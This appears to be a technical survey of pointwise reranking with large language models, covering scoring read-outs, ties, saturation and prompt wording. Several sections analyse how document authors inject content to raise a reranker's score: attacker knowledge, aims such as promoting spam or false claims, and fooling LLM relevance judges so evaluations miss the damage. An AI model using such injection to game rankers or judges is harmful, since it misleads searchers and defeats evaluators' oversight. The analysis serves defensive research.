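# Pointwise reranking with large language models: relevance prompts and sensitivity to injected content

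## What a pointwise reranker does and why its input cannot be trusted

A pointwise reranker is the part of a search engine that takes a query and the results of a faster search, scores each document separately, and sorts the list by score. A "document" can be any unit of text, and in most experiments it is a passage of about a paragraph. Increasingly, a large language model does the scoring. Software inserts the query and one document into a prompt template that asks whether the document is relevant, then converts the model's answer into a number. Microsoft, Google, Cohere and others sell reranking as a service, partly because it can be added to almost any existing search engine. However, a document's author often wants it to score highly, and the author's text goes directly into the prompt that produces the score.

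### One query through the pipeline

*Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) uses the example query "How long do fleas live?" A collection may hold millions of passages, far too many for a large model to read while someone waits, so the search runs in two stages. First-stage retrieval picks candidates from the whole collection, usually with BM25, a formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. A page on the flea's life cycle will come up, and a shop's page about flea remedies may too, since both mention fleas and living.

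The reranker then scores the candidates one at a time. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up with 100 candidates. For each one, the software fills the template, runs the model once and records a score. Lin and colleagues write this as $s_n = R(q, d_n)$, where the score depends only on the query and the *n*th document, not on the other 99. They cut documents at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and queries at 128. After 100 calls, the software sorts the documents by score to produce the final ranking. A reranker that Parry and colleagues studied gave a probability of relevance of only 0.11 to a two-sentence advert that said fleas live a long time and offered remedies. A passage that states the lifespan in days should score much higher and rank above it.

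The reranker can only reorder the pages it receives. If BM25 misses a good page, no later step can recover it. The same is true of a page that someone has doctored to get a high score from the reranker.

### What the model computes

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.5 becomes about −0.69 and 0.01 becomes about −4.6. This is convenient for scoring a whole phrase because multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms. The words or numbers that a relevance prompt requests as an answer, such as "yes" and "no", are called label tokens. The software can look up the probability of "yes" and build the score from it without waiting for the model to write anything.

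Models differ in how they process the prompt. An encoder-decoder model such as T5 has an encoder, in which every input token can draw on every other, and a decoder, which generates the answer. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes monoT5, a reranker that appears often in this literature, as a T5 model trained to answer "true" or "false". In a decoder-only model, such as GPT, Llama or Qwen, each token draws only on the tokens before it, and the answer is a continuation of the prompt. If the template puts the document before the query, a decoder-only model processes the document without having seen the query. BERT, an older encoder-only design, does not generate an answer word. Instead, a small extra layer turns the model's internal representation of the query-document pair into a score.

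Some rerankers are trained specifically for the task on many query-document pairs in one fixed template. A zero-shot reranker is a general model without this training. It follows the prompt, so its operator can change the wording at will.

### Test collections and nDCG@10

Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a dataset of real queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing and passages from the web pages that Bing returned, as *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) recounts. It has about 8.8 million passages. The Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, added careful human grades for a small number of queries: 43 in the passage task that Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, report, and 54 a year later, according to Craswell, Mitra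 and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track*. Assessors used four grades:

- 3: the passage is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2: it has some answer, though perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material.
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query.
- 0: it has nothing to do with the query.

The flea-remedy advert is probably a grade 1. Grade 2 can include a passage that contains a correct answer along with a lot of irrelevant text, so it is less clear how a model should grade a good passage after someone adds an unrelated sentence.

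The standard measure of a ranking is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Each document contributes its grade, divided by a discount that grows with its position:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the document in place $i$. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reranker puts three documents with grades 3, 0 and 2 in that order. The discounts are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the DCG is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, has a DCG of 3 + 1.262 = 4.262, so nDCG is 4 / 4.262 = 0.94. If the grade-0 document moves to first place, the order becomes 0, 3, 2, the DCG falls to 1.893 + 1 = 2.893, and nDCG drops to 0.68. These figures use linear gains. Another common version replaces each grade $g$ with $2^g - 1$, which gives 0.96 and 0.67 for the same two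 orders, so scores from papers with different conventions are not quite comparable.

nDCG@10 can understate the effect of an attack in two ways. A document that rises from place 90 to place 11 gains 79 places but leaves the score unchanged. The published figure is also an average over few queries, so if one query out of 43 falls from 1 to 0, the average drops by only 0.023. Lin and colleagues found that repeating their own training changed the score on a single dataset by about 0.003, and they treat gaps of that size as noise in ordinary comparisons between rerankers.

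On the 2019 queries, Lin and colleagues obtained 0.506 for BM25 alone. When they sorted BM25's 100 candidates by the human grades, they obtained 0.892, the highest score any reranker could reach with those candidates.

Two further collections test whether a method generalises. *BEIR* (2021) gathers 18 datasets covering nine retrieval tasks, including fact checking and argument retrieval. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) explains that it is meant to test systems on subjects for which they have no training data. *BRIGHT* (2024) is harder. According to *QReason* (2026), BRIGHT's 1,384 queries require inference, such as recognising which theorem applies to a mathematical problem when the two texts share few words. The best retrieval model in the original tests reached an nDCG@10 of only 0.243. Reranking can even lower scores on BRIGHT. On the biology part, *A Comparative Reproducibility Study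 of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.181 for BM25 and 0.102 after monoT5 reordered its results, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, grading passages one at a time without training for the task, reached 0.390.

### Scoring alone or comparing

Comparative reranking, the alternative to pointwise reranking, gives the model two or more documents at once. In pairwise reranking, the model picks the more relevant of two documents. In setwise reranking, it picks the most relevant document from a small group. In listwise reranking, it orders a whole list, usually in overlapping windows because models handle long lists poorly.

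| Family | Documents in one call | Calls for 100 candidates | Can one document's text affect the judgement of another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 100 | No |
| Pairwise | 2 | 9,900 for every pair in both orders; far fewer with a sorting algorithm | Yes |
| Setwise | A small group, such as 3 | About 123 to find the top ten by heapsort | Yes |
| Listwise | Often 20 | 9 for one pass with windows that advance by 10 | Yes |

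The pairwise figure follows from the 4,950 pairs that 100 documents form. The standard method, described in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026), asks the model about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counts a win only when the answers agree. Sorting algorithms avoid most of these comparisons because, as Podolak, Perić and colleagues point out in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025), two documents that are both clearly worse than the current leaders don't need to be compared. Li, Yu and colleagues measured the setwise count in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026). They also put all the remaining candidates into every prompt and ranked all 100 documents in 50 calls by having the model pick the best and the worst each time.

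Counting calls makes the comparative methods look slightly more efficient than they are. Pointwise calls are short and can run in parallel because none depends on another, while listwise windows must be processed in sequence. Listwise results, unlike pointwise scores, also depend on the order in which the documents arrive. Zhu and colleagues cite a test in which shuffling that order left listwise reranking worse than BM25.

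Pointwise reranking is simple, but it used to produce worse rankings than methods that compare documents. In results that Zhu and colleagues collected for the 2019 queries, a single model with 20 billion parameters scored 0.646 when it judged documents one at a time and 0.724 when it compared them in pairs. Pointwise reranking does better in newer results. On the same queries, a reranker with 3 billion parameters that Lin and colleagues trained scored 0.757, against 0.750 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ranking listwise without special training, though Sol was ahead on average over five years of TREC queries (0.653 to 0.641). Ebrahimi and colleagues tested both approaches with the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.748 when it graded passages and 0.518 when it had to choose the most relevant of 100 in one prompt. Their result shows that judging documents one at a time is not always weaker,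 but choosing among 100 passages at once is unusually demanding, so the gap is little evidence about listwise methods with small windows.

The table's last column matters most for security. In a pointwise system, a doctored document can outrank other documents but cannot change their scores. In a comparative system, the model also sees the doctored text while judging other documents. Evidence about one kind of system therefore only partly applies to the other. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a broad study of documents containing instructions, covers pairwise, setwise and listwise reranking but not pointwise.

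The distinction between pointwise and listwise reranking can be unclear in practice. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers without generating text. They sent it 20 passages per request, with a separate relevance question about each, and called this pointwise. Lin and colleagues sent it all 100 candidates in one request and listed it among the listwise rerankers. "Listwise" is the safer label when the concern is one document influencing another, because the passages share an input even when each has its own question.

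### Outsiders write the documents

The operator of a search engine writes the prompt template and the searcher writes the query, but almost anyone can write a document. The model receives all three as a single sequence of tokens. In monoT5's template, the words "Query", "Document" and "Relevant" introduce the parts, and Parry and colleagues stress that every term of the document interacts with every term of the prompt. The labels suggest where the document begins and ends, but they are ordinary text, and a document can contain the same words. BM25 doesn't have this weakness because it uses no instructions that could be confused with content. The word "relevant" in a document affects its BM25 score only if the query also contains "relevant".

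Injected content is text in a document that changes its score without making the document more useful to the searcher. Long before language models, web authors stuffed pages with popular search terms, sometimes invisibly. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) lists the places they used: the body, the title, hidden header fields, the web address and the text of links. Stuffing worked on engines that counted words, but it became easy to detect because heavy repetition shows up in those counts. Parry and colleagues add that operators fought spam by combining many signals, and that relying on one neural model to judge relevance limits their ability to do this. The extent of the limit depends on which other signals the operator keeps, and a reranker that runs after BM25 still has at least one independent check before it.

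How far an author can go depends partly on what the author knows:

- **The query.** Someone with a page about fleas can guess what people will type. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, note that the key terms are enough for one of their methods.
- **The template.** A company may keep its own private, but Podolak and colleagues print the templates they used and Ebrahimi and colleagues released theirs, so an author has good material for a guess.
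- **The model.** *PRADA* (2022) separates white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only submit queries and look at the results. Some black-box attackers see scores and others just the final order. *Led to Mislead* (2026) assumes only the order, and needs access to the target system only while preparing the attack.

Parry and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones that required the query and at least partial access to the model's weights or to an imitation of the model. Their attack requires the template but neither the query nor such access. This affects scale as well as difficulty, because text aimed at the template can, if it works, raise a page's ranking for every query without the rewriting that query-specific text needs.

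Authors also have different aims. The simplest is to promote one page, either for a single query or, as *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) also considers, for a whole set of queries. Tamber and Lin study an author who wants to spread a message and cares little which page carries it. Such an author can put an advert or a false claim into a passage that already ranks well. A third aim is to push good answers out of the top ten. The drop in nDCG@10 measures this damage directly, but for the first two aims, counting how often the page reaches the top few places is more informative, because searchers look there most.

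### Relevance judges have the same weakness

A relevance judge is a language model that grades documents for evaluation, as human assessors do at TREC. Its prompt can be nearly identical to a reranker's. Tamber and Lin's judges assign TREC's grades from 0 to 3, and Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same four-level scale for reranking. The main difference is that a reranker's score matters only relative to the other candidates' scores, while a judge's grade has meaning on its own and is used to compute measures such as nDCG. Lin and colleagues suggest using one model for both jobs and using its scores as a reward when training AI systems to search.

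Parry and colleagues warn that prompt-based judges, and training data labelled by such models, are vulnerable in the same way. If a document misleads both the reranker and the judge, the evaluation won't show the drop in ranking quality. In the earlier example, a grade-0 document rose to first place and nDCG fell from 0.94 to 0.68. If the judge had wrongly graded that document 3, the ranking's grades would have been 3, 3, 2 and its nDCG a perfect 1.

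## How the model's answer is turned into a relevance score

Sorting 100 documents works best when each has a different score, but a relevance prompt usually permits only a few answers. Most pointwise rerankers therefore sort by the probabilities the model assigns to those answers, which differ slightly from one document to the next.

### The yes/no score and the margin

Researchers call this approach relevance generation. In its simplest form it uses the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", $s_{\text{yes}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$, at the point where the answer would begin. A softmax, which turns a set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, then gives the score:

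$$f(q,d) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}})}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_{\text{yes}}}$ gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, called the margin. The score rises with the margin, so sorting by either produces the same order. A margin of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of 5 gives 0.993.

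The margin can order documents differently from the probability of "yes" alone, because the model also gives some probability to words other than "yes" and "no". Suppose "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 for one passage, and 0.30 and 0.05 for another. The first passage has the more probable "yes", but the second ranks higher because its margin is ln 6 = 1.79 against ln 3 = 1.10, which gives it a score of 0.86 against 0.75. Injected content can therefore raise a score by making "no" less likely, even if it doesn't make "yes" more likely.

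Implementations vary in small ways. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) reads both the capitalised and lower-case spellings of each word, and *ProRank* (2025) compares "0" with "1". ProRank uses logits, the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. The margin is the same whether it is calculated from logits or log-probabilities, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

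The yes/no score needs a reasonably large model if the model has not been trained for ranking. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, asked untuned Qwen models whether each of BM25's top 100 passages answered the query. Over ten collections, BM25 alone averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.432. Reranking with a 0.6-billion-parameter model cut this to 0.266, while 8- and 27-billion-parameter models raised it to 0.511 and 0.564. On the TREC queries, the smallest model gave essentially every candidate a probability of at least one half. Its ranking suffered because the differences between margins, which determine the order, carried little information; the high probabilities alone would not have spoiled it.

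The score can also help where a query and the wanted text share few words. *ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) used it to match reviewers' comments on scientific papers with the parts of the paper they concern. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, put the right part in the top ten 20.3% of the time, compared with 14.9% for BM25. The best model that compares separately encoded texts reached 19.1%, so the extra computation added only 1.2 percentage points.

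### Query likelihood

A different method asks for no judgement at all. The software shows the model a document and measures how probable the model finds the searcher's query as a continuation. Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*, start from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a passage $z$ given a query $q$ to the reverse:

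$$\log p(z \mid q) = \log p(q \mid z) + \log p(z) + c$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every passage. They also assume that $p(z)$, the chance that a passage is relevant before anyone sees the query, is equal for all passages. Only the first term is left, and they estimate it as the mean log-probability of the query's tokens:

$$f(q,z) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t} \log p(q_t \mid q_{<t}, z)$$

Here $q_t$ is the $t$-th token of the query, $q_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the query. The prompt is the passage followed by the instruction "Please write a question based on this passage". The software then feeds in the real query, rather than having the model generate one, and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token. Dividing by $|q|$ makes scores easier to compare between queries but doesn't change the order of documents for one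 query.

The equal-chances assumption drops $p(z)$ from the score, so an operator who knows that a site publishes spam can no longer account for that by setting a low $p(z)$.

Sachan and colleagues reordered BM25's top 1,000 passages with T0, a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages rose from 68.2% to 79.5%. The tuning improved results in a test on one dataset, where the top passage contained an answer for 36.7% of questions with T0 but only 22.0% with plain T5 of the same size. Scoring in the opposite direction, by how probable the passage is given the question, produced worse rankings than the original retrieval.

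Query likelihood looks weaker on TREC's graded passages. In *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2025), query likelihood with a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model had an average nDCG@10 of 0.541 on the 2019 and 2020 queries, compared with 0.661 for the score based on "yes" and 0.493 for BM25 alone. A likely reason is that a passage, such as the flea-remedy advert, can make a question easy to predict without answering it. Putting the best ten passages in the right order is also a stricter test than having an answer somewhere among 20.

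### Graded labels and two ways to read them

A yes/no prompt has no intermediate answer for a document that is only partly relevant. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) introduced prompts with intermediate options in *Beyond Yes and No* and scored documents by the probabilities of the options. One version uses the labels "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" and "Highly Relevant". Another uses a numerical scale from 0 to *k*. When a label has several tokens, the software adds their log-probabilities.

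With the labels numbered from 0 for the lowest to $K$ for the highest, and $s_k$ as the log-probability of label $k$, the expected relevance of a document is its probability-weighted grade:

$$\text{ER} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} k\,p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The yes/no score is the special case with two labels worth 0 and 1. Peak likelihood is simpler because it uses only $s_K$, the log-probability of the highest relevance label. This saves some computation because the software can skip the other labels. The name is a little misleading, since the highest relevance label need not be the most probable one.

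The two can disagree. Take three labels worth 0, 1 and 2, and two documents with these probabilities:

| Document | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 + 2 × 0.55 = 1.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 + 2 × 0.65 = 1.35 |

Expected relevance ranks A first, while peak likelihood ranks B first. A is almost certainly of some use, while B is either excellent or worthless. If the probabilities are accurate, expected relevance is the better choice for DCG with linear gains, because it puts the largest expected gains where the discount is smallest. With the other common gain function, $2^g - 1$, A still has the higher expected gain, but only by 2.05 to 2.00.

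Peak likelihood also uses the raw log-probability, without dividing by the total for all labels. The example assumes that the labels' probabilities add up to 1. If the model gave a fifth of B's probability to words outside the list, B's top label would have a raw probability of 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, and A would score higher on both measures.

In practice the choice seems to matter little. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues reranked BM25's top 100 documents on eight BEIR datasets with FLAN PaLM2 S, a Google model. BM25 alone averaged 0.434. Query likelihood reached 0.455 and the yes/no score 0.477. Their other prompts gave these averages:

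| Prompt | Expected relevance | Peak likelihood | Written answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels in words | 0.479 | 0.473 | – |
| Three labels in words | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.399 |
| Four labels in words | 0.497 | 0.493 | 0.426 |
| Scale from 0 to 4 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.445 |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 0.475 | – | – |

Intermediate labels added about 0.02 over two labels, but the gain varied by collection. The 0-to-4 scale raised the score from 0.359 to 0.419 on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, but only from 0.564 to 0.567 on the news collection Robust04. SciFact also improved even though its human labels are binary, so matching the human graders' scale doesn't explain the gain. Adding more options did not always help. A 0-to-2 scale scored 0.477, no better than yes/no, and a 0-to-10 scale did no better than two labels.

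An intermediate option probably helps by taking probability away from the top label when a document answers only part of the query. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues changed the value of "Somewhat Relevant" while keeping the other labels at 0 and 2. Average ranking quality stayed at 0.500 when they set it to 0. It fell to 0.478, about the level of two labels, when they set it to 2, so that it counted as much as "Highly Relevant". Averaging over several labels may also give a more precise estimate, but if that explained the gain, peak likelihood, which reads only one label, should do clearly worse.

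### Graded labels on newer models

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), led by a different Zhuang, reproduced the experiments on the same eight collections with FLAN-UL2, an open model that the 2023 work also covered, and confirmed the direction of these results. Every graded prompt scored higher than the two-label prompt, by 0.038 to 0.049 on average. The absolute scores were 0.005 to 0.024 below the original ones, and giving the model longer document excerpts didn't close the gap.

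Graded labels helped decision models such as Jev much less. Going from two labels to three added about 0.006 for both Clef-flash, a 9-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare, and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter pplx-decider, while Jev lost 0.008. Yet with three labels, pplx-decider averaged 0.548 and Jev 0.520, against 0.474 for FLAN-UL2. The 2023 gain may have depended partly on models that handled the binary question badly, but the decision models differ from the 2023 models in both type and age, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

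The two kinds of label can also be combined. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 rerankers to give both a true/false answer and a grade from 0 to 4, then averaged the two scores. On the TREC 2019 queries, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.712 to 0.733 and the 14-billion-parameter model from 0.699 to 0.733. A low baseline inflates the second gain, since the 14-billion-parameter true/false model averaged 0.719 across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The combined models also learned from grades supplied by another model, so the training data may account for some of the improvement.

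*ERank* (2025) trains a model to write a grade from 0 to 10 after reasoning, then multiplies the grade by its probability. This separates documents with the same written grade, but an uncertain higher grade can score below a confident lower one. A 7 with probability 0.5 scores 3.5, while a 4 with probability 0.95 scores 3.8. If the rest of the first document's probability is split evenly between 6 and 8, its expected grade is still 7, so scoring by expected relevance would put it well ahead.

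### Ties and saturated scores

In the last column of the 2023 results, sorting by the written grade on the 0-to-4 scale scored 0.445, against 0.502 for expected relevance from the same prompt. With five grades and 100 documents, at least 20 documents must share a grade, and their order has to come from something other than the model.

How much worse written answers perform than expected relevance depends on the rule for breaking ties, which the 2023 work did not report. In the reproduction, FLAN-UL2 wrote the lowest available label for 4,793 of 5,000 query-document pairs on TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers about the pandemic. When Zhuang, Ma and colleagues left tied documents in BM25's order, ranking by written grades on the 0-to-4 scale scored 0.481 on average, nearly the same as the 0.485 for expected relevance. The gap was 0.03 to 0.04 when the labels were words. When they put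 tied documents in random order, the scores for written answers fell to between 0.20 and 0.36. A respectable score for written grades can therefore come mostly from BM25's ranking.

Reading the probabilities removes most of these ties. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), expected grades over four labels left 99.6% of scores within a query distinct, though that system put 20 documents in each prompt. The yes/no score has a related problem called saturation, in which the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues found that the 0-to-4 scale could separate many documents whose two-label scores were all close to 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that 68% to 96% of the probabilities for "yes" were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, though its models judged answers to mathematical problems, not relevance.

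Scores crowded near 1 keep their order as long as the computer can store the differences between them, such as 0.9993 versus 0.9991. Many systems run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory, and just below 1 its values are about 0.004 apart. Any margin above roughly 6.2 then gives a score that rounds to exactly 1. BF16 values are much closer together near 0, so ties form mainly among high-scoring documents, whose order determines nDCG@10.

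In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of ties on 717 English queries with 100 candidates each. With Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B running in BF16, the best and worst possible orders of the tied documents differed by 0.256 in average nDCG@10. The model's reported score of 0.750 was higher than another reranker's 0.745, but averaged over all possible orders of the ties, it scored 0.684 against 0.742. The reported score was too high, probably because the dataset tended to list relevant documents first and the software kept that order for ties. Converting the logits to a 32-bit format just before the softmax cut the range from 0.256 to 0.011 with almost no overhead. Sorting by the margin should also help, because it skips the softmax, which squeezes the scores towards 1.

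Saturation also makes the effect of injected content harder to measure. Injected text that adds 1 to the margin raises a document's score from 0.50 to 0.73 if the margin was 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 if it was 5. The average change in probability will therefore understate the effect on documents that already score highly, where even a small gain can change the ranking.

Commercial interfaces may round as well. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, reranked 50 candidates for each of 300 scientific claims with Jev and with OpenAI's Decisions interface, both of which return a probability directly. OpenAI's returned exactly 0 for 78% of the pairs, and each service produced only about 100 distinct values, which is what rounding to two decimals would give. OpenAI's nDCG@10 stayed between 0.748 and 0.758 when ties were shuffled, mostly because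 the many zeros were at the bottom of the list. Jev returned no exact 0 or 1 in this test. But when Zhuang, Ma and colleagues asked Jev for one of four grades, its probability that a passage was relevant was exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of 2,786 pairs, and 158 of these contradicted the human label.

### When the interface hides log-probabilities

Every score so far except the written grade requires log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces restrict, often by returning only the most probable tokens, typically 20. This does little harm to a yes/no score. *Auditing the Judge* repeated its analysis with only the top 20 tokens, and the model's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones barely changed. Both labels were missing for at most 7 of 4,883 items, which received a neutral 0.5. If just one label is missing, setting its probability to zero would make the margin infinite. It is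 safer to use the log-probability of the last token on the list, because the missing label can't be more probable than that.

Operators who run an open model on their own server can avoid the gap by restricting the answer to the permitted labels. With this restriction, the server in *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* returned a log-probability for all 230,704 labels. These log-probabilities are calculated after the restriction, so they suit the yes/no score and expected relevance, but they don't include the raw value that peak likelihood uses.

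Some services return no log-probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (January 2025) listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among them, and proposed asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. In reranking, the average of the sampled grades estimates the expected grade, but separating documents with similar grades takes many samples. For documents A and B in the example above, with expected grades of 1.50 and 1.35, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 210 samples per document, which is 21,000 calls for 100 candidates.

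A decision interface, with the rounding described above, takes less computation, as does using the written grade and leaving ties in first-stage order. The second option needs one call per document, but BM25 then determines much of the final order.

### Adding comparison to separate scores

Another limitation of separate scoring is that the model judges each candidate without the others in its input, and no read-out can fix this. The most direct remedy is to put the candidates in one input and ask about each, as Lin and colleagues did with Jev. Dinzinger and colleagues tried this with Kev, a family of open decision models built on Qwen. The 27-billion-parameter version improved from 0.590 to 0.601, but the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 0.517 to 0.387. They suspect the drop was due to the length of the input, which was about 13,000 tokens for 100 TREC passages and at least 40,000 on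 BEIR.

Long and colleagues keep the prompts short by comparing every candidate with the same reference text, which they call the anchor. To build it, the software splits BM25's top ten documents into sentences and links those that share distinctive words. It divides the resulting network into two groups at its weakest connections, keeps the larger group because it treats that group as more typical, and joins ten of its sentences into a short text. The model reads the query, the anchor and one candidate, then chooses the more relevant passage. The probability of choosing the candidate becomes its comparative score. The software averages this score with one or more ordinary pointwise scores, a step Long and colleagues call post-aggregation of global context.

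With FLAN-UL2, adding the comparative score to the 0-to-4 score raised the average for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries from 0.677 to 0.713, and the average for eight BEIR datasets from 0.488 to 0.503. A version that also included query likelihood reached 0.712 on TREC with 300 calls per query, while comparing every pair of documents took 9,900 calls to reach the same score.

Most of the gain in these results came from the comparison itself. On TREC, the comparative score alone reached 0.710, while averaging two ordinary scores, yes/no and the 0-to-4 scale, gave only 0.682. But with the smallest model, Flan-T5-large (780 million parameters), the comparative score alone (0.608) was worse than the ordinary score based on "yes" (0.640), although averaging the two gave 0.665.

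The anchor weakens the isolation that makes pointwise reranking attractive for security. It consists of sentences from the retrieved documents, so if BM25 ranks a doctored page in the top ten, text from that page can end up in the reference the model uses to judge every other candidate.

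## The parts of a relevance prompt and the effect of changing each

Any text before the answer can change a pointwise reranker's score, and the operator chooses all of it except the query and the document. With the same model and the same relevance question, two prompt templates can produce rankings of very different quality. The difference is sometimes larger than the difference between ranking methods.

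### Five parts and two orderings

In *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected the prompts of earlier zero-shot rerankers, divided their text into five parts, and then added some wordings of their own.

| Part | Purpose | Options for pointwise prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Supplies the query and the document | Always present |
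| Task instruction | Asks for the judgement | Four wordings, such as "Does the passage answer the query?" |
| Output type | Sets the permitted answers | Yes/no, true/false, three grades in words, or a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Tone words | Add politeness, emphasis or pressure | None, or one of five, from "Please" to a threat of punishment |
| Role | Gives the model an identity | None, or a sentence introducing it as a ranking assistant |

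The order of the parts can also vary. The query can come before or after the passage, and the evidence can come before or after the tone words and output type. In these templates, the role always opens the prompt and the task instruction stays next to the query. Four task instructions, four output types, six tone options, two role options and four orders give 4 × 4 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 768 prompts.

The two templates below ask the same question and permit the same answers. The first puts the query before the passage and the evidence before the output type:

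```
Is this passage relevant to the query?
Query: {query}
Passage: {passage}
Answer Yes or No.
```

The second adds a role and a tone word, and reverses both orders:

```
You are a search assistant that ranks passages.
Please answer Yes or No.
Passage: {passage}
Is this passage relevant to the query?
Query: {query}
```

With the second template, a decoder-only model processes the passage without the query, but the query's tokens can attend to the whole passage. Some operators also put delimiters around the passage or add a warning about its contents, mainly to protect against injected instructions.

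### What 768 prompts did to five models

Sun and colleagues ran every prompt on five open models, reranking BM25's top 100 documents for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries and for TREC-COVID. Including the pairwise, listwise and setwise prompts, they tested 1,248 prompts, which took more than 12,400 GPU-hours. The table gives nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries for the four pointwise prompts from earlier work and the best of the 768.

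| Model | Four earlier prompts, lowest to highest | Best of 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8 billion parameters) | 0.516–0.648 | 0.692 |
| Flan-T5-XL (2.9 billion) | 0.605–0.669 | 0.701 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11.3 billion) | 0.407–0.656 | 0.686 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.558–0.641 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.376–0.481 | 0.533 |

BM25 alone scores about 0.506 on these queries. Reranking with Llama 3 made BM25's ranking worse with all four earlier prompts and improved it slightly with the best prompt. Someone who had tried only one of those four prompts would have concluded that the model was useless for pointwise reranking.

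The larger Flan-T5-XXL's scores varied more across prompts than Flan-T5-XL's, and its best prompt scored lower. Its score of 0.407 came from a prompt with the 0-to-4 scale, which had done well in the earlier experiments on label scales, so a well-supported choice can still fail on another model or with other surrounding text. Minor formatting mattered much less. Standardising the quotation marks and line breaks of an existing pairwise prompt changed its score on TREC-COVID with Llama 3 from 0.801 to 0.797.

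Pointwise ranking varied more with wording than the three comparative methods did. The study's design probably exaggerates this difference, because the pointwise prompts combined four task instructions with four output types, while every pairwise prompt used the same instruction and output type.

Comparing the best prompt of each method has a similar problem. On the 2019 queries with Flan-T5-Large, the best pointwise prompt scored 0.692 and the best pairwise prompt 0.672. But the pointwise score is the best of 768 attempts and the pairwise score the best of 48, all on the same 43 queries, so pointwise ranking had many more chances of a lucky result. The experiment does support the weaker conclusion that when two methods have each been tried with one prompt, the wording may account for much of the difference between them.

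### What the winning prompts have in common

Five models were each tested on three collections, which gives 15 best pointwise prompts, one for each pairing of model and collection. Of these, 12 gave the model a role, 13 put the passage before the query, and 11 put the evidence before the tone words and output type. No single combination was best for every pairing. The most common task instruction appeared in seven of the 15 prompts, as did the yes/no output type.

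A part can be common among the winning prompts because it was common among the candidates, so these percentages alone don't show which parts to use. The clearest example is tone words, which appeared in 82% of the winning prompts across all four ranking methods. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that tone words can help, but five of the six tone options were tone words, so about 83% of prompts picked at random would contain one.

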